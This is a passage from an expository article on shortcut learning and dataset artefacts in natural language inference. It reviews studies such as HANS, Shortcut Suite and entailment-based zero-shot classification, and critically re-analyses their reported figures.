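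A dataset can also have artefacts when partial-input models score poorly on it. Feng and colleagues made a version of SNLI in which the premise was replaced by the name of the correct label. Each hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label, so no hypothesis-only model could beat chance, but a model given both parts could score 100% by copying the label. They found a milder case in the real SNLI, where a BERT model given only the hypotheses reached 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One of them was "The young boy is crying", which the model correctly labelled a contradiction when given the word "camera", presumably because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

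The gap between the partial and the full score can also be small because the task is hard. On the second round of test items in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset built to be difficult for models of the time, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with the full input and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. According to the paper, the items were too difficult for the model to gain anything from the premise.

### Models that have not trained on the dataset

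The baselines described so far learned a dataset's cues from its own training items. If a zero-shot model does well on partial input, there must be another explanation.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 33 percentage points. Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorisation alone explained the result. The models' preferences for individual options didn't fully explain it either, so the models were probably comparing the options with one another. Sometimes a model could even infer the missing question, but a score achieved that way doesn't measure what the test was meant to measure.

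Those models are now several generations old. In a 2025 follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the question was withheld, reasoning raised accuracy in about half of the cases, and the written reasoning often included attempts to reconstruct the question. They therefore argue that success on partial input is not always a sign of a flaw.

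*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this test to language models that judge what went wrong when an AI agent failed at a task. It compares each judge with a simple predictor that has access only to cues, and it counts gains (items that only the judge gets right) separately from losses (items that only the predictor gets right). Suppose the predictor is right on 60 items out of 100 and the judge on 65. The 5-point difference may come from 5 gains and no losses, in which case the judge could be following the same cues and adding a little, or from 30 gains and 25 losses, in which case it is clearly doing something else. Anyone who labels texts with a zero-shot model and has a few hundred correct labels can make the same comparison, for example with a classifier that is given only the headline of each article.

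### Datasets written by language models

Developers increasingly have language models write the training and test items that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, recreated part of SNLI with hypotheses from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. BERT-based classifiers that saw only these hypotheses were 86 to 96% accurate, compared with about 70% on the original. More than 10,000 of the contradictions GPT-4 wrote contained the phrase "swimming in a pool".

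A model would plausibly be worse than a crowd in this respect, because hundreds of workers have different habits, some of which cancel out, whereas one model with one prompt has a single set. All three models date from 2023, and there seems to be no published repeat with current ones, which may write more varied text. But the test takes little effort, so a developer who plans to train or evaluate a classifier on model-written items has little reason to skip it.

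Artefacts can also remain after translation. *AmericasNLI* (2021) is a translated NLI test set for languages with very little training data, derived from SNLI and MultiNLI. Models given only its hypotheses reached up to 44.2% accuracy, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

### Test items in the training data

A model can also answer without the full input because it was trained on the item and its label, which is called contamination. Labelled items can enter through pre-training text, as Aarab cautioned, or through instruction tuning. The Flan collections, for example, include SNLI and MultiNLI. A model tuned on them has been trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses, so prompting it to do NLI without examples is not zero-shot in the sense that Yin and colleagues required. This is true even if no test item has leaked, because the training items contain the same artefacts as the test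 items.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared the scores of GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. The models did considerably better on the older datasets, even after an adjustment for difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models rarely beat the majority baseline by a significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt. That last finding is weak evidence about models from 2026, which are far more capable. There is still reason to doubt scores on old public datasets, because newer models are trained on more years of web text in which those datasets may appear.

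Contamination and artefacts are hard to distinguish by score alone, because both let a model choose the right label without doing the task. Using texts written after the model's training data was collected rules out memorised items but not artefacts. A new test set written by the same kind of workers with the same instructions will probably contain similar artefacts, such as frequent mentions of sleeping people and cats.

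## What happens when entailment models are used to classify

Entailment-based classifiers are trained on NLI data with well-known artefacts, most of which come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested whether these faults carry over to different tasks, such as labelling news stories or film reviews. They used some BERT models that Yin and colleagues had released and trained others themselves. Three of their six datasets came from the 2019 study: Yahoo topics, emotions and disaster needs. The others were AG News (stories from four news sections), SST-2 (positive and negative sentences from film reviews) and Snips (commands to a voice assistant, with seven intentions).

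### BERT without NLI training

The baseline was pre-trained BERT, with no training on NLI data. One of BERT's pre-training tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows another in a document or comes from somewhere else. Ma and colleagues turned this into a classifier. They paired each text with one sentence per label, such as "It is related with sports", and chose the label whose sentence BERT rated most likely to appear next to the text. They tried the label sentence both after the text and before it.

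The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first four datasets and F1 for the last two. ESA is an older method that compares the text and the label through related Wikipedia concepts and ignores word order. The other three models were trained on the NLI datasets RTE, FEVER and MultiNLI.

| Classifier | Yahoo | AG News | SST-2 | Snips | Emotions | Disaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 28.6 | 73.3 | 55.5 | 63.4 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
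| BERT without NLI, text first | 50.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
| BERT without NLI, label first | 53.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| BERT with RTE | 43.8 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| BERT with FEVER | 40.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT with MultiNLI, best run | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |

With the label sentence first, plain BERT matched or beat every NLI-trained model on the first four datasets. But its lead on SST-2 depends on the wording of the hypotheses, which were "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible". With "The person feels good" and "The person feels bad" instead, plain BERT fell to 69.3% and the MultiNLI model rose to 78.3%.

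NLI-trained models scored highest on emotions and disaster needs, but a different one led each time. On disaster needs, the MultiNLI model did worse than plain BERT in either order. The most common label in that dataset is "none". Plain BERT assigned six to eight labels per text on average, while the RTE model assigned about one, which is close to the correct number. Entailment is a stricter condition than being a plausible next sentence, which probably helped the RTE model recognise texts to which no label applied. Strictness wasn't enough, though, because the MultiNLI model also assigned about one label per text and still had the lowest score.

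Ma and colleagues suggest that NLI training weakens what BERT has learned about topics and tone, especially if the model picks up spurious cues. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could do this even without artefacts. Replacing crowd workers' sentences with naturally occurring text did not protect BERT's knowledge of topics. It reached only 19.9% on Yahoo after training on CommitmentBank, an NLI dataset based on such text, and 17.8% when it trained on MultiNLI first.

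### Same NLI score, different classifiers

Ma and colleagues then trained BERT on MultiNLI five times, varying the random seed, learning rate and number of passes through the data. All five models distinguished entailment from the other two labels about equally well, with 90.0 to 90.8% accuracy on MultiNLI's development set. Their accuracy as text classifiers varied much more, from 26.9 to 50.2% on Yahoo and from 50.0 to 77.7% on AG News, though only from 66.1 to 70.9% on SST-2. Five models trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset, scored between 9.1 and 46.4% on AG News, where always giving the same answer yields 25%.

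All five MultiNLI models learned from the same items with the same artefacts, so the artefacts alone can't explain why one model got nearly twice as many Yahoo topics right as another. Ma and colleagues point to underspecification, which means that many settings of a model's parameters fit the training data equally well and nothing in the training favours the ones that also work on other tasks. Artefacts might still contribute if some models depend on them more than others. Testing this would require measuring how much each model depends on artefacts and checking whether the less dependent models classify better.

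Differences between runs can also look like effects of the training data. The RTE model in the table beats the FEVER model on Yahoo, but it is the one Yin and colleagues released, which scored 43.8%, and the best of the five new RTE runs reached only 28.6%. Comparing NLI datasets using one model each therefore gives very weak evidence about whose artefacts are less harmful. Plain BERT's lead on Yahoo is better supported, because none of the five MultiNLI runs matched even the lower of its two scores.

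The spread in accuracy shrank when Ma and colleagues used labelled texts to choose which version of a model to keep. They used five Yahoo topics to make the choice and tested on the other five, where accuracy ranged from 44.2 to 51.7%. The smaller set of topics may explain part of the improvement. The method also requires labelled texts from the target task, which zero-shot classification is supposed to make unnecessary.

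### Errors traced to single words

Many NLI artefacts can affect classification only in limited ways, because every text is paired with the same hypotheses. A cue that lies only in the hypothesis, such as "nobody", can't help the model distinguish one text from another. At most it produces label bias, a preference for some labels regardless of the text. This may have happened on SST-2, where all three NLI-trained models tended to label negative sentences positive. "Great", the word that stood for the positive label, is much more frequent in the three NLI datasets than "terrible".

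A cue in the text itself can do more harm. For the command "rate current essay a zero", the FEVER model gave the correct hypothesis, "i want to rate a book", an entailment probability of 0.14 and chose another label. With "one" in place of "zero" the probability was 0.63, and with "five" it was 0.76. The error fairly clearly comes from an artefact in FEVER, where "zero" occurs in 407 pairs where the evidence refutes the claim and 122 where it supports it.

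Words shared by the text and the label name can also mislead a model. All three models classified "book a bakery for lebanese on january 11th 2032" as a request to rate a book, presumably because "book" appears in both the command and the hypothesis.

Other errors can occur without annotation artefacts. One user asked for "a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4". The MultiNLI model gave "i want to book a restaurant" a probability of 0.012 and adding a song to a playlist 0.017, so it chose the playlist. Replacing "restaurant" with "place" in the hypothesis raised the probability to 0.918. The low probability for "restaurant" is reasonable as a judgement of entailment, since four people might want a hotel. But the classifier has to pick the best of seven labels, and when the text strictly entails none of them, tiny differences in probability determine its choice. Better NLI data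 would not necessarily prevent such errors.

These are selected cases, and Ma and colleagues caution that such patterns may not be the models' main way of working.

### Shuffled words

Ma and colleagues shuffled the words of each text to see how far the models depend on words alone. The MultiNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on Yahoo and 2.7 on AG News. They took the small effect of shuffling as a sign that the models may predict from shallow word patterns.

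A model that labels shuffled news stories correctly is not necessarily using a shortcut, because the words themselves are good evidence of the topic. Anyone who reads "penalty", "striker", "Madrid" and "goalkeeper" in any order will file the story under sport, and will usually be right. ESA can't use word order at all, yet it scored 73.3% on AG News.

Shuffling is more informative where word order affects the label. "Good acting, not a bad script" and "bad acting, not a good script" contain the same words but express opposite verdicts. On SST-2, where ESA did barely better than always giving the same answer, shuffling lowered the MultiNLI model's accuracy by 6.4 points, the FEVER model's by 9.5 and plain BERT's by 13.5, so all three evidently make some use of word order. The RTE model's accuracy did not fall, but it was only 52.5% on the original sentences and had little room to drop.

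On Yahoo, the MultiNLI model gave the same label before and after shuffling in only 54.8% of cases. Its accuracy hardly changed, so about as many texts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A classifier that identified the topic from a few telling words would have kept most of its labels, so the result looks more like erratic prediction than a stable shortcut based on words.

### Training against the shortcuts

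If shortcuts learned from NLI data hurt these classifiers' performance, training that weakens the shortcuts should improve it. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the MultiNLI model's reliance on word overlap, the shortcut of treating a hypothesis as true because it repeats the premise's words.

Data augmentation adds training items that break the rule, for example by swapping subject and object, so that "the dog chased the cat" comes with "the cat chased the dog" and the label "not entailed". The other two methods first train a deliberately limited model that sees only how much the two texts overlap. Let $b(y \mid x)$ be the probability that this bias-only model gives to label $y$ for item $x$. Reweighting multiplies each item's influence on training by $1 - b(y \mid x)$ for its correct label. If overlap alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the item counts for 0.1,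 and if overlap gives it 0.2, the item counts for 0.8. The bias product trains the main model $m$ as part of a pair:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto b(y \mid x)\, m(y \mid x)$$

Since $b$ already captures what overlap can predict, there is little benefit in $m$ learning it too. After training, the user classifies with $m$ alone.

HANS, a challenge set whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words, tests whether the debiasing worked. The next table also includes the average of the five ordinary runs.

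| BERT trained on MultiNLI | HANS | Yahoo | AG News | SST-2 | Snips | Emotions | Disaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary run | 53.0 | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| Average of five ordinary runs | – | 39.0 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 74.1 | 18.1 | 16.2 |
| Data augmentation | 67.3 | 47.3 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Reweighting | 64.5 | 43.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
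| Bias product | 65.4 | 48.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |

Debiasing raised HANS accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Ma and colleagues saw no real improvement in classification, apart from small gains on emotions and disaster needs, where scores were very low. But their baseline was their best ordinary run. All three debiased models scored 4 to 12 points higher than the average ordinary run on Yahoo and AG News. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because ordinary runs differ by more than 20 points on these datasets and the paper doesn't report the spread for the debiased models.

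*UNMASK* allows a fairer comparison, with three runs of each kind of model. It also directly measures how much a model depends on a cue. GPT-4o rewrites a MultiNLI item to remove the cue while keeping the label correct. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new item without access to the old label. The measure is how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls between the old item and the new one.

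Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the definition of overlap. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points, and shortening hypotheses that were much longer than their premises lowered the probability of "neutral" by 11 points. BERT and RoBERTa both depended on all of these cues. These figures are upper limits on the effect of any single cue, because the edits often remove several cues at once. In an audit of 50 edited NLI items, a human reviewer found that the original label no longer clearly applied to five.

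*UNMASK* seems too firm in counting one cue as unused by both models. The cue is "always", "all" or "every" in the premise together with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, and it is the one most strongly associated with a label. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, about as much as for some cues that the paper counts as used. The drop was not statistically significant, but only 27 edited items were available, so whether the models use this cue remains an open question.

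The debiased models in *UNMASK* did depend less on the cues. A version of the bias product cut the measured effects in BERT by about half, although this varied widely between runs, and raised HANS accuracy from 52.4 to 63.8%. When the same kind of model was used as a zero-shot classifier, accuracy went from 81.2 to 82.0% on SST-2 and from 66.8 to 61.0% on AG News. Another method retrains only BERT's last layer, on data balanced so that the cues no longer predict the label. It cut the effects by 62% but lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 3.4 points, and its SST-2 accuracy was 81.0%. The SST-2 results are steady enough between runs to rule out a large benefit, but the AG News results vary too much to rule out a gain or loss of several points.

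HANS accuracy was also a poor predictor of classification accuracy in other comparisons. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS, the same on SST-2 and 9 points lower on AG News. Training a second model with extra weight on the items the first got wrong was the only method that clearly improved RoBERTa's classification. It raised accuracy by 9 points on AG News and 3 on SST-2, but lowered it by 2 on HANS. For BERT, the same method lowered average accuracy on AG News by 12.6 points.

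Reliance on word overlap is therefore a fault of NLI models, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they classify badly. This conclusion covers only cues that someone has identified and trained against. *UNMASK* can't detect shortcuts based on topic or style, for instance, because it needs cues that a short program can check. A rare cue such as "zero" in FEVER could also cause errors without changing average accuracy much.

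### Does better NLI lead to better classification?

Aarab tested models newer than BERT and RoBERTa, including DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT. The benchmark measures NLI skill by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model scores an entailed hypothesis above one that is not entailed. Among the eleven entailment-based classifiers, classification F1 rose almost linearly with AUROC. The relationship was similar for the instruction-tuned language models, looser for the rerankers and absent for the embedding models.

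The five BERT runs don't contradict this. Their NLI scores were within one point of each other, so the runs don't test the effect of the much larger differences between models in Aarab's comparison.

The correlation is also weak evidence that artefacts are harmless. Aarab trained nine of the eleven classifiers on the same five NLI collections that supplied the NLI test, so a high AUROC may partly reflect artefacts in those collections. Larger and better pre-trained models also tend to do better on both tasks, which would produce a correlation even if the NLI training added little. The benchmark includes BERT without NLI training, which scored only 0.08 on Yahoo, but it classified by comparing numerical representations of the text and the label. The benchmark did not test the next-sentence method that had done so well in 2021.

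Aarab concludes that entailment-based classifiers have reached a plateau, although large models still beat small ones by 3.5 points of F1 on average, and training on more NLI datasets added about 6 points. The best entailment-based classifier scores well below the best reranker. But that reranker is about 20 times the size of the largest entailment-based classifier in the benchmark, so the plateau may not extend to much larger entailment models.

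Results on single datasets remain hard to predict. Two of Aarab's large DeBERTa models had the same training data and differed only in whether they were trained to distinguish two NLI labels or three. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 overall, but 0.53 and 0.28 on Yahoo topics, so choosing the one with the higher overall score would have meant much worse results on Yahoo. For the large BERT models, the same change in labels raised the Yahoo score from 0.21 to 0.33.

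## Tests that edit the text to be classified

One way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to add or remove the cue without changing the correct label. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, for example, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) put sentences such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" in front of Yelp reviews. The city has no bearing on the rating, so a classifier that changes its label is responding to something irrelevant.

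The other way is to use a challenge set, a collection of texts in which the cue points to the wrong label, as "sent back" does in the kettle review.

Both designs prove little without a comparison. An edit can cause errors simply by making the text strange, and a model can fail a challenge set because it gives nearly every text the same label.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the challenge set on which Ma and colleagues later tested their debiased models. It targets three rules that a model might use in place of working out what follows from a premise:

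- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

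All three conclusions are wrong, but the rules work well on ordinary NLI data. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 items that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (such as "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can get them right by adding a second shortcut about negation.

HANS has 30,000 items, generated from 30 sentence templates. For each rule, half the items are entailments and half are not. McCoy and colleagues chose the nouns and verbs so that every sentence describes something plausible, and they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed".

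BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's test items. On HANS it got 95 to 99% of the entailed items right, but 4 to 16% of the non-entailed ones. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" (premise) and "The artist mentioned the senators" (hypothesis). Linguists got 97% of the HANS items right and crowd workers 76%, so the items aren't too hard for people. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed items.

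McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentences of the same types to the training data, and BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. In another run, they left out passive sentences that entail their active form. BERT got every sentence of that type wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the similar passives it had trained on, which were all non-entailments.

### Six cues and eight prompted models

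BERT learned these rules from MultiNLI, so we can't infer from its failure what a prompted language model would do. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such models on a collection called Shortcut Suite. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini-Pro, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral 7B.

The baseline is a balanced set of 3,000 MultiNLI items. Three of the six cues are the HANS rules, each tested on 3,000 HANS items. Yuan and colleagues made the test sets for the other three cues by editing the baseline items. For negation, they appended a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. For position, they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis. For style, they used a model to rewrite the premise in biblical English.

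The study used four kinds of prompt: a plain zero-shot question, a few-shot prompt with three solved MultiNLI items, and a version of each with an added instruction to reason step by step before answering. The table gives percentage accuracy for the plain zero-shot prompt.

| Model | Baseline | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
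| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |

GPT-4 lost 31 points when the hypothesis ended with a true but irrelevant negation. It lost 18 points on the position set, which adds clauses that are just as irrelevant but contain no negation, so a negation shortcut does not explain all of the 31-point loss. Gemini-Pro lost 23 points on the negation set and 20 on the position set, so most of its loss on the negation set may come from the unusual extra text. The comparison is rough, because the position clauses are repeated and half of them are in the premise. But Yuan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on the negation set, which is what a negation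 shortcut would produce.

Some of the edits may also have changed the correct label. Two of the six negation clauses are "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", and a careful reader could say that a premise about something else doesn't entail either of them. This would affect only the entailed items that received one of these clauses, about 11% of the set, so it can't explain the whole drop for GPT-4. The style set has a similar weakness, since a model that rewrites a sentence can change its meaning as well as its style.

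The most relevant result for text classification comes from a smaller test on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Adding the same negation clauses lowered GPT-4's accuracy in labelling sentiment from 93.0 to 90.2% and Gemini-Pro's from 92.7 to 87.8%. Across the eight models, accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 8 points, and the models gave the negative label more often. The clauses therefore had a fairly small effect on accuracy in sentiment classification, although they greatly reduce it in NLI. This makes sense because adding an unsupported clause to a hypothesis makes it look less like something the premise entails, while a film review with the same clause is still just as favourable.

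### A shortcut or a favourite label?

Gemini-Pro scored 47.2% on HANS items where the hypothesis is a constituent of the premise but does not follow from it. Yuan and colleagues compare this with its 76.2% on the baseline and call it worse than guessing, which they put at 50%. But their example prompt offers three labels, two of which mean "not entailed", so random guessing would score about 67%.

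A low score on non-entailed HANS items can also come from label bias. A model that always answers "entailment" gets every entailed HANS item right and every other item wrong, as does a model that follows the overlap rule. HANS alone can't distinguish the two because all its hypotheses reuse the premise's words, so telling them apart also requires results on ordinary items.

With three solved examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the entailed HANS items and 0% on the others for all three rules. Label bias is a likelier explanation than shortcuts, because the model scored only 35.6% on the baseline, about what it would get by giving every item the same label. Yuan and colleagues, however, describe it as the model most affected by shortcuts. Llama 2 70B had almost the same HANS scores with this prompt, at least 99.6% on entailed items and at most 3.6% on the others. But it scored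 57.8% on the baseline, which would be impossible if it nearly always answered "entailment" there. It evidently used a shortcut, answering "entailment" when the words overlapped.

Label bias can also make a model look robust. Mistral 7B got 75.9% of the non-entailed constituent items right, far more than Gemini-Pro, but it got half of the entailed ones wrong. A fairer measure is the percentage of entailed items that a model labels "entailment" minus the percentage of non-entailed items that it labels "entailment". A perfect model scores 100, and a model whose answers don't depend on whether the hypothesis follows scores 0, whichever label it gives more often. The next table applies this measure to Yuan and colleagues' scores on the constituent items.

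| Model | Zero-shot: entailed | Zero-shot: not entailed | Difference | Step by step: entailed | Step by step: not entailed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 40.2 | 7.7 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 | 47.2 | 25.1 | 74.9 | 58.9 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.6 | 25.4 | −14.0 | 63.4 | 34.1 | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95.9 | 0.8 | −3.3 | 53.9 | 41.7 | −4.4 |
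| Llama 2 70B | 77.8 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 72.0 | 25.3 | −2.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79.4 | 14.6 | −6.0 | 76.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.8 | 75.9 | 24.7 | 71.2 | 58.4 | 29.6 |

Gemini-Pro and Mistral 7B turn out to be equally good at telling the two kinds of item apart. They just lean towards different answers.

### Do larger models use shortcuts more?

Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot results for Llama 2 don't support their conclusion that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The 7B, 13B and 70B models scored 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9% on the non-entailed constituent items, which shows no trend, and 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7% on lexical overlap.

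With solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items fell from 33.1 to 12.1 to 1.6% as model size increased, and the other two HANS sets show the same pattern. But accuracy on the entailed items rose from 55.9 to 92.4 to 99.6%, because the larger models answered "entailment" more often whether or not it was right. The 70B model was no worse than the 7B model at telling the two kinds of item apart, since neither could do it.

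Llama 3 fits the claim somewhat better. Zero-shot accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items fell from 40.1% for the 8B model to 11.1% for the 70B model, but accuracy on lexical overlap rose from 89.2% to 96.8%. With step-by-step reasoning, the 8B model scored 68.6% on the constituent items and the 70B model scored 71.6%. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule about size, and GPT-4 did better than every Llama model on these items.

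### Reasoning step by step

Yuan and colleagues recommend step-by-step reasoning as the remedy, and one of their main examples is Llama 2 13B. Its accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items rose by 40.9 points, but the table shows that its accuracy on the entailed items, the other half of the set, fell by 42 points. The model had therefore become less inclined to answer "entailment" and no better at judging when to do so.

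GPT-4's improvement on the same items is real, because it kept its accuracy on the entailed ones. On the subsequence items, reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on the non-entailed half from 73.5% to 61.3%. On the negation set, reasoning reduced Gemini-Pro's loss from 23 points to 7.5 and GPT-4's from 31 to 23. Reasoning therefore helped the better models with some cues and hurt them with others, and most of the smaller models still could not tell entailed constituent items from non-entailed ones.

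The same mistake can also appear in a model's written reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them, Gemini-Pro restated the premise correctly, but then wrote that the hypothesis expressed the same idea and answered "entailment".

Yuan and colleagues tried to measure such faults by having an NLI model look for contradictions between the steps of each explanation. By this measure, most models produce explanations that contradict themselves more than half the time. I would not rely on this measure, because it passed only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items, where GPT-4 got every answer right with step-by-step reasoning. A good explanation of why a hypothesis doesn't follow has to include two incompatible statements, and the NLI model may well count that as a contradiction.

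Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The stated confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often far above accuracy, especially on the sets with cues. They take this as a sign that models are more confident when they follow a shortcut. But the gap can also widen because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. If a model reports 90% confidence on every text and its accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40.

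### Hypotheses the model already believes

Unlike the cues in HANS and Shortcut Suite, which are visible in the text, some cues depend on what the model remembers from pre-training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for such cues by replacing the premise with an unrelated one about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't. After the swap, the right answer is almost always "not entailed". In a hand check, only 9.6% of the items were still entailments.

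McKenna and colleagues separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They call a hypothesis attested if the model classifies it as true, which suggests that the claim appeared in the model's training data. GPT-3.5 classified the random premise as entailing the hypothesis in 41.3% of cases when the hypothesis was attested and 18.8% when it was not. The first rate was 2.2 times the second for GPT-3.5, 1.9 times for Meta's LLaMA-65B and 2.0 times for Google's PaLM-540B. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered both rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

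This comparison is between different hypotheses, and attested ones may differ from the rest in other ways. Swapping the names is a better test because it doesn't change whether the entailment holds. If "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", then "Helsinki exports tons of apples" entails "Helsinki exports apples". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with random names that are rare in news text, and 55.3% with random names that are common. If memory played no part, these figures should have been about equal.

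When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", a weaker cue became more visible. All three models were more likely to predict entailment when the premise used rarer words than the hypothesis. This is often a sound guess, because specific words are rarer than general ones and can entail them, as sprinting entails running, but in this test the premises were random.

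All of these experiments except a small zero-shot test of GPT-4 used prompts with four solved examples, because zero-shot performance was poor and close to random for LLaMA and PaLM. In the zero-shot test, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 85.1 where relying on memory would give the right label, well above the 70.3 that random guessing can reach at best. Where relying on memory would give the wrong label, it scored 67.6, only slightly above the best random score of 62.0.

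These models are long out of date. Wang and Song experimented with famous names in current models and found a similar but much milder effect. In their experiment, the models' memory never overrode the content of the text.

### Cue conflicts in models from 2026

The newest models in Shortcut Suite are from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same items. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a related problem. Its questions ask for practical advice, so the results apply to classification only by analogy.

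The study began with a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots answered that they should walk. The short distance is a misleading cue for walking, because the car has to be at the car wash too.

A model that answers "drive" isn't necessarily using the hidden constraint, since it may give that answer whether or not the constraint applies. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which one small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. For example, a person who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. Their measure, selectivity, is how often the model gives the cautious answer (here, "drive") when the constraint applies, minus how often it does so when the constraint is removed. This is the same kind of subtraction as the one applied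 to HANS above.

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious answer when it was needed, but also in 18% of cases when it wasn't. The corresponding figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 99% and 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model. Human raters' figures were 96% and 10%, but their ratings had also been used to select the test questions, which biases these figures in their favour. All ten models applied a missing constraint more often than they overlooked a real one, so a test containing only the questions with a real constraint would have overrated them all. Car-wash questions remained the hardest. When an object had to be at the destination, the models answered correctly 73% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 47% of the time.

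In a separate experiment with seven open-weight models, Li and colleagues tested how the distance cue combines with the constraint of needing the car. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how much more probable "walk" was than "drive". The preference for walking fell with distance in nearly the same way for a car wash as for a coffee shop. Needing the car shifted the preference towards driving at every distance, but the preference still varied with distance, which should no longer have mattered. GPT-OSS-120B got the original question right mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

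Telling four of the models to think step by step changed selectivity by about one percentage point at most, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The models ran with their default reasoning settings, so some were probably reasoning already. The result is evidence against adding the instruction to a prompt, but it doesn't show how the models would do with reasoning switched off.

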